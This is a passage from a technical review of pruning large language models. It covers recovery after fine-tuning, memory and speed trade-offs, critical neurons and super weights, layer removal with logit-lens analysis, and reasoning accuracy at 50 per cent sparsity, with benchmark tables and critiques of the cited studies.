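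The recovery may be narrower than it looks. Siam and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and suggest that their training data was too uniform to support broad generalisation. They give the example of a run that used only GSM8K's training problems. A model tuned that way could relearn GSM8K-style solutions without regaining general mathematical ability.

Qian and colleagues measured this difference on Qwen2.5-7B. They ran a short LoRA fine-tuning (150 steps) on GSM8K and, separately, on a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. They then tested the models on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice test that neither had trained on. With their own scoring rule, the results were:

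| Neurons removed | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MathQA before | MathQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40.8% | 50.9% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| 40% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 34.7% | 35.6% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 16.2% | 30.3% | 31.7% |

The GSM8K column comes from the model tuned on GSM8K, and the MathQA column averages the two tuned models. At 40 per cent pruning, fine-tuning added 20 points on GSM8K, which matched the training data, and one point on MathQA. Part of this gap reflects the format. GSM8K requires a written solution, and the pruned model may have needed to relearn how to write one, while MathQA only asks it to rank options. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat recovered GSM8K accuracy as recovered mathematical ability. Longer retraining on broader data can recover more, but it takes much more compute.

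### Memory and speed

Siam and colleagues measured memory use and speed with one request at a time:

| Neurons removed | 7B memory (GB) | 7B tokens per second | 1.5B memory (GB) | 1.5B tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.26 | 35.8 | 2.90 | 46.2 |
| 10% | 13.15 | 38.5 | 2.71 | 47.3 |
| 20% | 12.16 | 39.9 | 2.55 | 48.8 |
| 25% | 11.69 | 40.3 | 2.39 | 49.0 |
| 30% | 11.06 | 40.9 | 2.26 | 49.4 |
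| 35% | 10.56 | 42.7 | 2.14 | 50.1 |

Memory use keeps falling in proportion to the number of weights removed, by 26 per cent at the highest pruning ratio. Speed improves less, by 19 per cent for the 7B model and 8 per cent for the 1.5B model. If reading weights from memory took all the time, removing 26 per cent of them would make the 7B model about 35 per cent faster. Some of the time per token evidently goes to other work, and that share is larger in the 1.5B model.

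Qian and colleagues got similar figures on a faster card. Removing 30 per cent of the neurons from Qwen2.5-7B cut memory use from 14.3 to 11.1 gigabytes and sped up text generation by about 19 to 22 per cent, depending on the pruning rule. The delay before the first token changed less predictably. With a 512-token prompt and the same cut in every layer, it fell from 53 milliseconds to 51 at a pruning ratio of 30 per cent, then to 36 at 40 per cent.

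Removing the first 25 per cent of neurons from the 7B math model saved 2.6 gigabytes and increased speed by 13 per cent, but lowered its GSM8K score by 11.6 points. Removing the next 10 per cent saved another 1.1 gigabytes and increased speed by a further 6 per cent, but lowered the score by another 25 points.

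## Removing a handful of critical neurons

The curves so far come from methods that remove the parts of a model that seem to matter least. Siam and colleagues reversed their ranking to remove the most important neurons first, and deleting about 10 per cent of a model's neurons ruined its performance in its speciality. Other researchers have looked for the smallest removal that ruins a model's performance on everything. In many models, removing a few units or even a single weight is enough.

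In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, from the Llama-3, Gemma, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Disabling three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.48 to 22,315, or about three and a half orders of magnitude. Disabling three in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. The paper's abstract mentions a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude alongside the 72B model, but that figure comes from Gemma-7B.

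Both models are useless after the neurons are removed, but in different ways. A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 256,000. The damaged Gemma's perplexity is far higher, so it must be putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

### What Qin and colleagues call a neuron

Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B. If a neuron is a hidden unit of a feed-forward block, the sense used so far, the model has about 2.4 million (80 layers of 29,568). Counting every output of every attention and feed-forward matrix gives only about 7 million. It is unclear what the 1.1 billion refers to, so "three in 1.1 billion" is not a reliable ratio.

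A neuron is formally defined as an activation with a layer number and an index, and masking sets it to zero. Most of the critical neurons belong to the down matrix, whose outputs a feed-forward block adds to the hidden vector. Masking one of them therefore probably stops one block from changing one position of that vector, which is the same as zeroing a row of 29,568 weights. If so, masking the three critical neurons in the 72B model is equivalent to zeroing about 89,000 weights, a little over one in a million of the model's weights.

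### Ranking by noise, then masking

The search needs one short text, and Qin and colleagues used a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They add random noise to the text's embeddings 100 times and record how far each unit's activation moves from its value on the clean text:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

The score is an absolute difference, with no adjustment for a unit's usual size, so units with very large activations have a head start.

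To test the ranking, the next step masks the top unit, then the top two, and so on until perplexity has risen tenfold. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, this took three units for several kinds of text in five languages. Texts shorter than about ten tokens gave unstable results.

For some models, the number of critical units depends on how large a rise in perplexity is required. In Gemma-7B, masking three units is enough for a tenfold rise and also for a rise of 20 orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needs 45 masked units for a tenfold rise, and masking its top 1,000 still doesn't raise perplexity a hundredfold. So not every model has a tiny set of units whose removal is fatal, or at least this method doesn't find one in every model.

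### Nothing happens until the last one

The paper's example uses the question "What is the capital of France?" and removes the DeepSeek model's three critical units one at a time. The model still works without the first two. Once the third is also removed, it responds to this question, and every other one tried, with a row of backslashes.

Qin and colleagues checked this more thoroughly on two small instruction-tuned models with four critical units each, masking every possible combination:

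| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Measuring loss smooths out some of the earlier cliffs, but not this jump. In the 1B model, removing the worst set of three units adds 0.33 to the loss, and removing all four adds 11.4. Qin and colleagues call this a phase transition, though a jump at the fourth of four units can't show the scaling behaviour that physicists look for. A simpler interpretation is that the units are redundant, and the model keeps working as long as one of them remains.

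The critical units cluster in the first and last layers. Removing units elsewhere does less damage, but the effect is not trivial. Masking the 1,000 top-ranked units at the up and gate matrices raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity from 13.5 to 498.

After masking, the three largest models tested scored zero on seven benchmarks. One of these is a four-option test on which guessing would score about 25%, but incoherent text counts as a wrong answer. The zeros show that the models can no longer write coherently, not that they have lost their knowledge.

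### Single weights

An earlier paper from Apple, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that the original LLaMA-7B depends on a single weight in the down matrix of an early layer. Setting it to zero cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, including some larger than this one, left accuracy at 69.2 per cent. Most of the models examined have no more than three such "super weights", but Phi-3-mini has six.

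Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, removing weights at the published positions, and all five collapsed. A model that loses the ability to write can still keep much of its ability to rank answers. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent.

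They also zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. However, size was never the criterion for identifying critical weights, and two of the five models are the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, whose instruction-tuned versions collapse in the table above. The null result mostly shows that looking for large weights is a poor way to find critical ones.

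Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found critical weights more effectively by multiplying each weight by its gradient, as LLM-Pruner does. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme values of this product, or 0.5 per million, brought Llama-3.2-3B's scores close to zero on most of their tests. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B collapsed at 2 per million or fewer. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by gradient alone did far less damage.

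Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found candidate super weights in every mixture-of-experts model tested, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text without them. Its three super weights are in three separate experts, which *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical.

### Unusually large activations

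A weight this important works by creating an enormous activation. If one neuron $k$ has an unusually large activation $x_k$ and its weight $W_{jk}$ in the down matrix is also unusually large, their product swamps the contributions of all the other neurons to output $j$:

$$y_j = \sum_{m} W_{jm}\,x_m \approx W_{jk}\,x_k$$

The skip connections then carry $y_j$ through the later layers almost unchanged. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al.) first described such values, some of which are 100,000 times larger than other activations. They stay much the same whatever the input, so they act like a constant that the model has learned to rely on. Later layers direct much of their attention to the tokens that carry them.

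*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations arise in a single layer, across model sizes and families. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that one position of the vector entering that layer's feed-forward block triggers them. When the value $t$ at this position is large, a neuron's up and gate values both grow in proportion to $t$, so its activation grows with $t^2$. The block's output then reduces to a mixture of a few columns of the down matrix. The large entries of these columns are in exactly the positions where the massive activations appear, and a super weight is presumably one of those entries.

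Losing such a value is fatal probably in part because the normalisation step before each block divides a vector by its length. For example, after normalisation, the first three entries of the vector (1, −1, 1, 1000) have size 0.001. Without the 1000 they have size 0.58, nearly 600 times larger, so every later layer receives inputs unlike any it received in training.

Qin and colleagues got results that fit this account when they multiplied the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B by different factors instead of zeroing them. Halving the units raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, while cutting them to 30 per cent of their original values raised it to 2,194. Reversing their sign raised it only to 25.8, which suggests that the size of these values matters much more than their sign. Removing one normalisation step at a time didn't restore a masked model's performance, which counts against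 this account, but the other steps were still in place.

The loss of massive activations explains only part of the damage from deleting a super weight. When Yu and colleagues deleted LLaMA-7B's super weight, restoring the large activation by hand raised average accuracy from 35.1 to 50.1 per cent, which recovered about 43 per cent of the loss. That share may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores match the original model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is 31 per cent of the loss.

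### Do pruning scores protect these units?

Pruning methods mostly keep the critical weights. Magnitude pruning keeps the super weight of LLaMA-7B because it is among the few thousand largest of the model's 6.7 billion weights. Wanda should protect it even more firmly, since the input to a super weight is also unusually large, and would remove it among the last in its row. LLM-Pruner's score is high for the critical weights that Datta and colleagues found if the sign is ignored. Removing the weights with the lowest signed scores also breaks the model, because the weights with the most negative scores are critical too.

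Small weights that read a massive activation are less safe under magnitude pruning, which ignores inputs.

Siam and colleagues' selectivity score also looks risky, because a neuron that drives a massive activation on any text, whether mathematics or conversation, scores close to zero. That puts it in the middle of the ranking, where deeper pruning would eventually reach it. This might contribute to the break after 25 per cent in the 7B math model, though they didn't test it.

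### The ratio alone doesn't determine the damage

Three removals from LLaMA-7B make the point:

| What goes | Weights removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 1 | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights | 7,000 | 6.08 |
| Half the weights, chosen by Wanda | 3.2 billion | 7.26 |

The Wanda figure comes from the separate experiments described earlier. A pruning ratio specifies how many parts of a model to remove, but not which ones. At any ratio there are a huge number of possible selections, and the damage can range from negligible to total. A published curve shows the results of one selection rule, so if it bends at 50 per cent, the position of the bend depends on both the model and that rule. With a rule that looked for super weights, the same model would collapse at 0.00000001 per cent.

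Averages can hide how random removal affects a model. If a model can't work without one particular unit, removing a random 10 per cent of units breaks it in about one run in ten and may barely affect it in the others. If it fails only when four particular units are all removed, it fails in about one run in 10,000 when 10 per cent of units are removed and one in 16 when half are. In each of 100 trials, Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random units at the up matrices of Llama-3.2-1B, under 1 per cent of the units there. Mean perplexity rose from 17.9 to 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Perplexity can't fall far below its starting value, so such a wide spread suggests that many trials did little damage and a few did a great deal.

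### Does this matter for ordinary pruning?

Critical neurons may matter little in ordinary pruning, since nobody removes the most important weights on purpose. Wanda and SparseGPT remove half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights with a small, smooth rise in loss, which doesn't look like the loss of a critical set. Finding the critical units also takes a deliberate search. In the three largest models, masking up to 1,000 units ranked by activation size or by gradient size did far less damage than masking the few that Qin and colleagues found.

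The number of critical neurons and the method needed to find them depend on the model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after losing five neurons at the gate matrix, and activation size alone was enough to identify them. InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the image content.

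But a badly chosen pruning rule can accidentally remove the critical units that these searches look for. In the LLM-Pruner experiments, deleting the groups with the smallest weights did far more damage than deleting groups at random. The objection holds only for rules that avoid the critical units, so it can't support a critical ratio that applies to every rule.

It is still unclear whether critical units contribute to the collapses at 60 or 70 per cent sparsity. One could test this with little compute by pruning a model with Wanda in small steps and checking at each step whether the massive activations are still there. If they disappear at the step where the loss jumps, restoring a few weights might move the turning point. If they remain after the jump, ordinary over-pruning is a different failure from the one caused by removing critical units.

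## Removing whole layers

LLaMA-2-70B can lose nearly half of its 80 layers and still answer exam questions almost as well as before, even though deleting three badly chosen units can ruin a model with 72 billion weights. Once nearly half the layers are gone, removing a few more drops LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy to chance. The curve for layer removal looks more like a real threshold than any other pruning curve, and it has the most detailed proposed explanation.

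### Why a model can run with layers missing

Each layer adds a correction to the vector that it receives, so the vector after the last of $L$ layers is the input plus all the corrections:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l)$$

Each layer adds a correction to the vector it receives, so the final vector is a sum. Deleting a layer removes one term from that sum and slightly changes the input to every later layer, so it can do more harm than losing one of many independent terms. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, argue that the damage stays small as long as the missing correction is small compared with the vector. For example, adding a correction of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 100 turns the vector by only about three degrees. Deleting an early layer should do more harm than deleting a late one, since the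 error passes through more layers.

The first evidence that a network can survive losing a whole layer came from image networks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which only networks with skip connections did so. The 2023 paper repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy without retraining.

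Late layers also seem to depend little on one another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes the computations of later layers, and found that the effect is minimal in the second half of the model. One proposed cause, summarised in *Void in Language Models* (2025), is the normalisation step before each block. It allows the running vector to grow with depth, so a late block changes the vector proportionally less and does almost nothing.

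### Flat accuracy, then chance

To remove $n$ layers, Gromov and colleagues compared the vector entering each layer with the vector entering the layer $n$ places later, and deleted the $n$ layers between the pair of vectors with the smallest angle. In most models these layers were in the deeper part of the network but did not include the final layer. They then fine-tuned the model briefly with LoRA on C4 web text to "heal" the join.

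On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed roughly flat at first and then dropped to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the LLaMA-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the first Qwen models. Healing changed these percentages only slightly. Qwen had unusually similar blocks among its early layers, which probably caused the method to cut there by mistake.

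Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same pruning ratios where accuracy collapsed. With healing, it rose slowly and linearly, even at the ratios where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Gromov and colleagues measured HellaSwag and GSM8K scores on LLaMA-2-70B and found that they fell as soon as any layers were removed, with no plateau. Whether scores hold steady and then collapse therefore depends on the test, even for the same model with the same layers removed.

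### The SLEB curve

*SLEB* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2024) deletes each layer in turn, measures the loss on calibration text, and keeps the deletion that gives the lowest loss. It then repeats the search on the shortened model, because a layer's importance changes once its neighbours are gone. In OPT-6.7B, ranking all the layers once picks 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, which are nearly consecutive. The repeated search picks 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11 and does much less damage.

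The next table shows results for SLEB on LLaMA-2-7B. The Wikipedia perplexities, except the dense model's, come from Ma and colleagues. All other values come from Song and colleagues. Accuracy is averaged over five multiple-choice tests.

| Layers removed | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Loss added | Perplexity, C4 | Loss added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | – | 7.26 | – | 69.0% |
| 10% | 6.47 | 0.17 | 9.34 | 0.25 | 62.2% |
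| 20% | 8.11 | 0.23 | 12.3 | 0.28 | 56.8% |
| 30% | 13.8 | 0.53 | 17.4 | 0.35 | 51.9% |
| 40% | 29.9 | 0.77 | 32.1 | 0.61 | 45.9% |
| 50% | 106 | 1.27 | 86.0 | 0.99 | 40.7% |

(SLEB rounds up to whole layers, so "10 per cent" means four of 32.)

Under the 0.3 rule, SLEB's turning point is 20 per cent on both texts, one step earlier than for FLAP and SliceGPT. Its curve is also steeper than SliceGPT's, which reaches a perplexity of only 19.5 at 50 per cent. Part of that gap comes from SliceGPT's reliance on calibration text that matches the test text. When both methods are calibrated on Wikipedia but tested on C4, SLEB at 20 per cent has a perplexity of 12.3 and SliceGPT 26.1.

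Accuracy falls gradually, by five to seven percentage points at every step, until it is close to the 35 per cent expected from guessing. The accuracy of the larger LLaMA-2-70B also falls gradually, from 76.6 to 56.5 per cent when half its layers are removed.

### Where the right answer appears

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, try to explain the cliff by looking at when, on the way through the layers, a model starts to favour the right answer. They use the logit lens, which treats the model as if it ended early. It takes the vector after layer $l$, applies the final normalisation and multiplies by the output matrix, which gives a score (logit) $z$ for every answer option. The decision margin $m_l$ is the score of the correct option minus that of its strongest rival, averaged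 over all the questions:

$$m_l = \text{average of } \big(z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{best rival}}\big) \text{ after layer } l$$

If the correct option scores 2.0 after some layer and the other options score 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5, that question contributes 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. If the correct option scores 6.0 a few layers later and the highest-scoring wrong option scores 4.0, the question contributes 6.0 − 4.0 = +2.0.

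In the dense models, the margin is negative through the early and middle layers, then abruptly turns positive and stays positive. The layer where the sign changes is the transition point, which separates the silent phase before it from the decisive phase after it. The transition point is layer 18 of 32 in LLaMA-3-8B, 19 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

The model's predictions still change during the silent phase. In about the first 13 layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the logit lens gives the same option for almost every question. Between layers 13 and 18, the predictions spread out over the options, and then the correct option becomes the most likely.

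### Why late layers can go and earlier ones then cannot

Shi and colleagues delete one layer at a time, always the one whose output points most nearly in the same direction as its input, and recompute the scores after each deletion. If accuracy drops sharply, they restart from a different set of layers. The path for LLaMA-3-8B, with layers numbered from 0, goes like this:

1. The first 11 deletions on the final path are layers 18 to 28. The vector entering layer 18 is already about to favour the right answer, and each deleted layer would have changed its direction only a little. The margin shrinks but remains positive at the output.
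2. The twelfth deletion is layer 17. Layers 0 to 16 now feed directly into layers 29 to 31. The vector leaves layer 16 before the correct option has taken the lead, and only three layers are left to finish the job.
3. The margin is now negative at every layer, including the last, and accuracy has collapsed. The next deletions, layers 10, 2, 11 and 9, take away still more of the silent phase.

LLaMA-2-7B follows the same pattern. Pruning removes layers 19 to 29 first, and the model has collapsed once layer 14 is gone too, again at 12 of 32 layers (37.5 per cent). On this account, the model fails because the transition point has moved past the end of the network. Supervised fine-tuning partly restored the transition at 37.5 per cent, but at 40.6 per cent and above it couldn't raise the margin above zero.

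A comparison of internal vectors also fits this. When half of LLaMA-3-8B's layers were removed, the average vector at the end of the model most resembled layer 24 of the dense model, while the vector at the answer position resembled only layer 9. Similarity alone is weak evidence, though, because Shi and colleagues also found a case where the vectors at the answer position matched well but accuracy was at chance.

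### How well the mechanism explains a threshold

The account offers a reason why accuracy drops suddenly, which few explanations of pruning damage do. The correct option's margin over the others can shrink gradually, but the score will hardly change until another option overtakes it. The account may also explain why healing smooths the loss but not the accuracy, a question Gromov and colleagues left open. Most tokens in web text have little to do with picking an answer, so average loss could recover while the model's ability to pick one stays impaired.

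Some of the evidence is causal, because Shi and colleagues intervened on the layers. LLaMA-3-8B's average score over seven tests was 68.7 per cent after they deleted only layer 17, and 75.9 per cent after they deleted only layer 19. It was 59.2 per cent without layers 17 and 18, and 66.6 per cent without layers 18 and 19. Adding random noise to the vectors also lowered the margin far more in the silent phase than in the decisive phase, but noise added early can grow through more layers, whatever those layers do.

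These experiments show that the layers just before the transition matter more than those just after it. They don't show that cutting into the silent phase causes collapse, and several results count against that stronger claim:

- Layer 16 also belongs to the silent phase, but deleting it leaves 74.8 per cent, about a point less than deleting layer 19. Even the worst pair leaves the model far above the 36 per cent or so that guessing would earn.
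- Qwen3-4B loses layer 2, deep in its silent phase, as its fourth deletion. Shi and colleagues class the model as not yet collapsed at that stage, with 11 per cent of its layers gone.
- Four of the first seven layers that SLEB deletes from LLaMA-2-7B (14, 11, 10 and 15) come before the transition point, and the curve bends no more sharply there than in the steps that follow.

The LLaMA runs also don't separate the effect of which layers are deleted from the effect of how many are already gone. Layer 17 was the twelfth layer deleted, and perhaps deleting any twelfth layer would have done serious damage. A fair control would delete 12 early and middle layers and keep the late ones, or delete layer 30 instead of layer 17 as the twelfth. Shi and colleagues report neither control.

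They report a correlation of −0.96 across model-task pairs between the transition point and the pruning ratio at which accuracy collapses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only three models and two have nearly the same transition point. The correlation mostly reflects the difference between Qwen3-4B and the two LLaMAs, and Qwen3-4B differs from them in many other ways as well.

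A model with a negative average margin isn't necessarily guessing. Guessing does produce a negative margin, because the correct option must beat the best of three rivals. But LLaMA-3-8B still got 55 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a four-option science test, after deleting layers 17 and 18 pushed its margin below zero. The lens also adds uncertainty, since a vector may contain the answer in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), which uses related measures on Qwen2.5 models, describes them as somewhat unstable.

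The format of the test may matter most. Shi and colleagues found that dense LLaMA-2-7B scores at chance on HellaSwag, while Song and colleagues measured 76 per cent for the same model. The most likely reason is that Shi and colleagues ask for the letter of an option, while Song and colleagues compare the probabilities of the full answers. MMLU, where Gromov and colleagues found their cliff, is also usually scored by letter. If this explanation is right, the cliff could partly come from the model losing the ability to connect an answer with its letter, and scores on tests that compare full answers would decline more evenly, as they do with SLEB.

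### The cliff moves with the rule

Even on tests with lettered answer choices, the number of layers that can be removed before accuracy collapses depends on how the layers are chosen. On its first path, the algorithm removed seven layers from LLaMA-3-8B before restarting. The new path, from the same model and with the same score, reached 11.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SimDiff* on LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose dense version averages 62.8 per cent accuracy over eight tests. The average fell to 52.8 per cent when ShortGPT, which considers only the direction of the vector, removed six layers, and to 36.8 when it removed eight. With SimDiff, which also considers the size of each layer's correction, the scores were 53.0 and 49.0. ShortGPT's score rose slightly, to 39.2 per cent, with ten layers removed, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that depends only on the number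 of layers.

Chen and colleagues also report a perplexity of 123,628 for SLEB on Mistral-7B at a pruning ratio of 20 per cent, against 16 for SimDiff. The SLEB figure seems more likely to come from a fault in the run than from the method itself. SLEB always makes the deletion that gives the lowest loss on its calibration text, so it would have to run out of harmless deletions very early to reach a perplexity this high.

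Some tasks do need the late layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed 25 per cent of the layers, a ratio at which the LLaMA models of Shi and colleagues could still answer multiple-choice questions. GSM8K accuracy fell from 79.3 to 0.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.4 to 2.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Even on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need no long solution and were scored only on the first token of the answer, average accuracy over three model families fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent.

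### Could it apply to neurons and single weights?

Shi and colleagues tested only layer removal, and only on multiple-choice questions. They list pruning within layers as future work, but the explanation doesn't extend to it easily. Uniform pruning removes weights or neurons from the silent phase as soon as it begins, so if that phase were as fragile as the explanation implies, even light pruning should do damage. But Wanda can zero 40 per cent of LLaMA-2-7B's weights and add only 0.1 to the loss.

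A weaker version could still hold. Weight pruning might make each layer push the vector a little less towards the right answer, so that the margin crosses zero at later layers as sparsity rises, and eventually not at all. Computing the margin after every layer as Wanda raises the sparsity in small steps would test this with little compute. If the crossing moves towards the last layer and disappears just as accuracy collapses, weight pruning and layer removal fail in a similar way. If the margin instead shrinks at every depth and the crossing stays where it is, collapse under weight pruning needs another explanation.

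## Reasoning, reliability and speed after a 50 per cent cut

Language models usually still have good perplexity after half their weights are zeroed, which is why so many papers on unstructured pruning report their main results at 50 per cent. In *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), zeroing half the weights with Wanda cut LLaMA-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 76.8 to 19.5 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 86.7 to 75.8.

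### How UNICOMP scores a model

The main comparison uses the instruction-tuned versions of these two models. It covers Wanda and SparseGPT, each once with the zeros placed anywhere and once with them in the 2:4 pattern. The baselines are quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original.

The "knowledge" score comes from five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The "reasoning" score comes from GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions at graduate level. For each group of $N$ tests, the score is the average share of the dense model's accuracy that survives:

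$$S = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{accuracy of compressed model on test } i}{\text{accuracy of dense model on test } i}$$

A score of 100 means no loss, but a model that has lost all its ability can still score above zero by guessing. Guessing earns 25 per cent on MMLU, which is 41 per cent of the dense LLaMA's 61.4. A model that guessed every answer would score about 43 across the five knowledge tests. A model that failed every mathematics problem and guessed on GPQA-Diamond would score 25 for reasoning.

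### Reasoning after pruning

All figures in this table are accuracies in per cent, except the two rows of retention scores for each model:

| | Dense | Wanda | SparseGPT | Wanda 2:4 | SparseGPT 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| MMLU | 61.4 | 40.6 | 48.3 | 27.6 | 28.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
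| Knowledge score | 100 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 61.1 | 67.7 |
| Reasoning score | 100 | 40.2 | 47.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 54.3 | 55.6 |
| GSM8K | 86.7 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| MATH-500 | 75.6 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.8 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 |
| Knowledge score | 100 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| Reasoning score | 100 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 50.5 | 46.8 |

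Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression has a "knowledge bias": it preserves factual knowledge but damages reasoning. The gap between the two scores is real, but both are distorted because they give credit for correct guesses. After pruning with Wanda, LLaMA keeps 25 per cent of its accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500. Its reasoning score reaches 40 only because GPQA-Diamond, where the pruned model does no better than chance, contributes 70. On MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, the model keeps 66 per cent of its accuracy but only 43 per cent of its margin over chance. With 2:4 pruning, LLaMA does barely better than chance on MMLU and still gets a knowledge score of 61.

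Perplexity does little to predict the difference between the two models. Wanda raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.61 to 8.61, which adds 0.43 to the loss. In the separate measurements described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B's loss rose by 0.44. Yet GSM8K scores fell by 57 points in one model and 11 in the other.

Qwen's MATH-500 score still falls by more than 30 points. Qwen may lose more on MATH-500 than on GSM8K because the dense model solves three quarters of the MATH-500 problems, including many that need long solutions. The dense LLaMA solves fewer than a third, presumably the easier ones, and the pruned LLaMA keeps the same share of those correct answers as it does on GSM8K.

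The evidence that pruning hurts other languages more than English is weaker. LLaMA's "multilingual and cultural" score under Wanda is 68, well below its knowledge score, but half of that score comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. On Global-MMLU-Lite, which has MMLU-style questions in 14 languages, the pruned LLaMA keeps 73 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 66 per cent on the English MMLU. The claim fits GPTQ, a quantisation method, better, since accuracy under GPTQ is unchanged on the English MMLU but falls by 12 per cent on the multilingual version. Instruction-following scores also fall after pruning, but the test has only 300 prompts, and most of the differences at 50 per cent are within its sampling error.

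### Does it matter where the zeros go?

Von Rad and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B in one region at a time: the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks, the first half of the layers or the second half. Each version lost 9.62 per cent of its weights. Knowledge scores stayed between 93 and 97, while reasoning scores fell to between 10 and 21. They interpret this as evidence that reasoning is fragile regardless of which region is pruned.

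These numbers are hard to believe. Removing 50 per cent of the weights everywhere left a reasoning score of 40, so removing under 10 per cent should leave much more. A score of 10 is also below the floor of 25, and even with zero on both mathematics tests it would mean about 10 per cent accuracy on the four-option GPQA-Diamond. The models were probably giving answers that the scoring software couldn't read, which suggests a fault in the prompts or the set-up. *To Reason but Not to Stop* summarises an earlier study of compressed reasoning models, which found that the feed-forward blocks of later layers are disproportionately important for preserving reasoning.

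### Bigger models, and smaller dense ones

The same 50 per cent does far less damage to larger models. This table gives GSM8K accuracy for Qwen3 models and for two Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a four-bit quantisation method, AWQ, for comparison:

| Model | Dense | Wanda | SparseGPT | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 67.8 |
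| Qwen3-4B | 84.5 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
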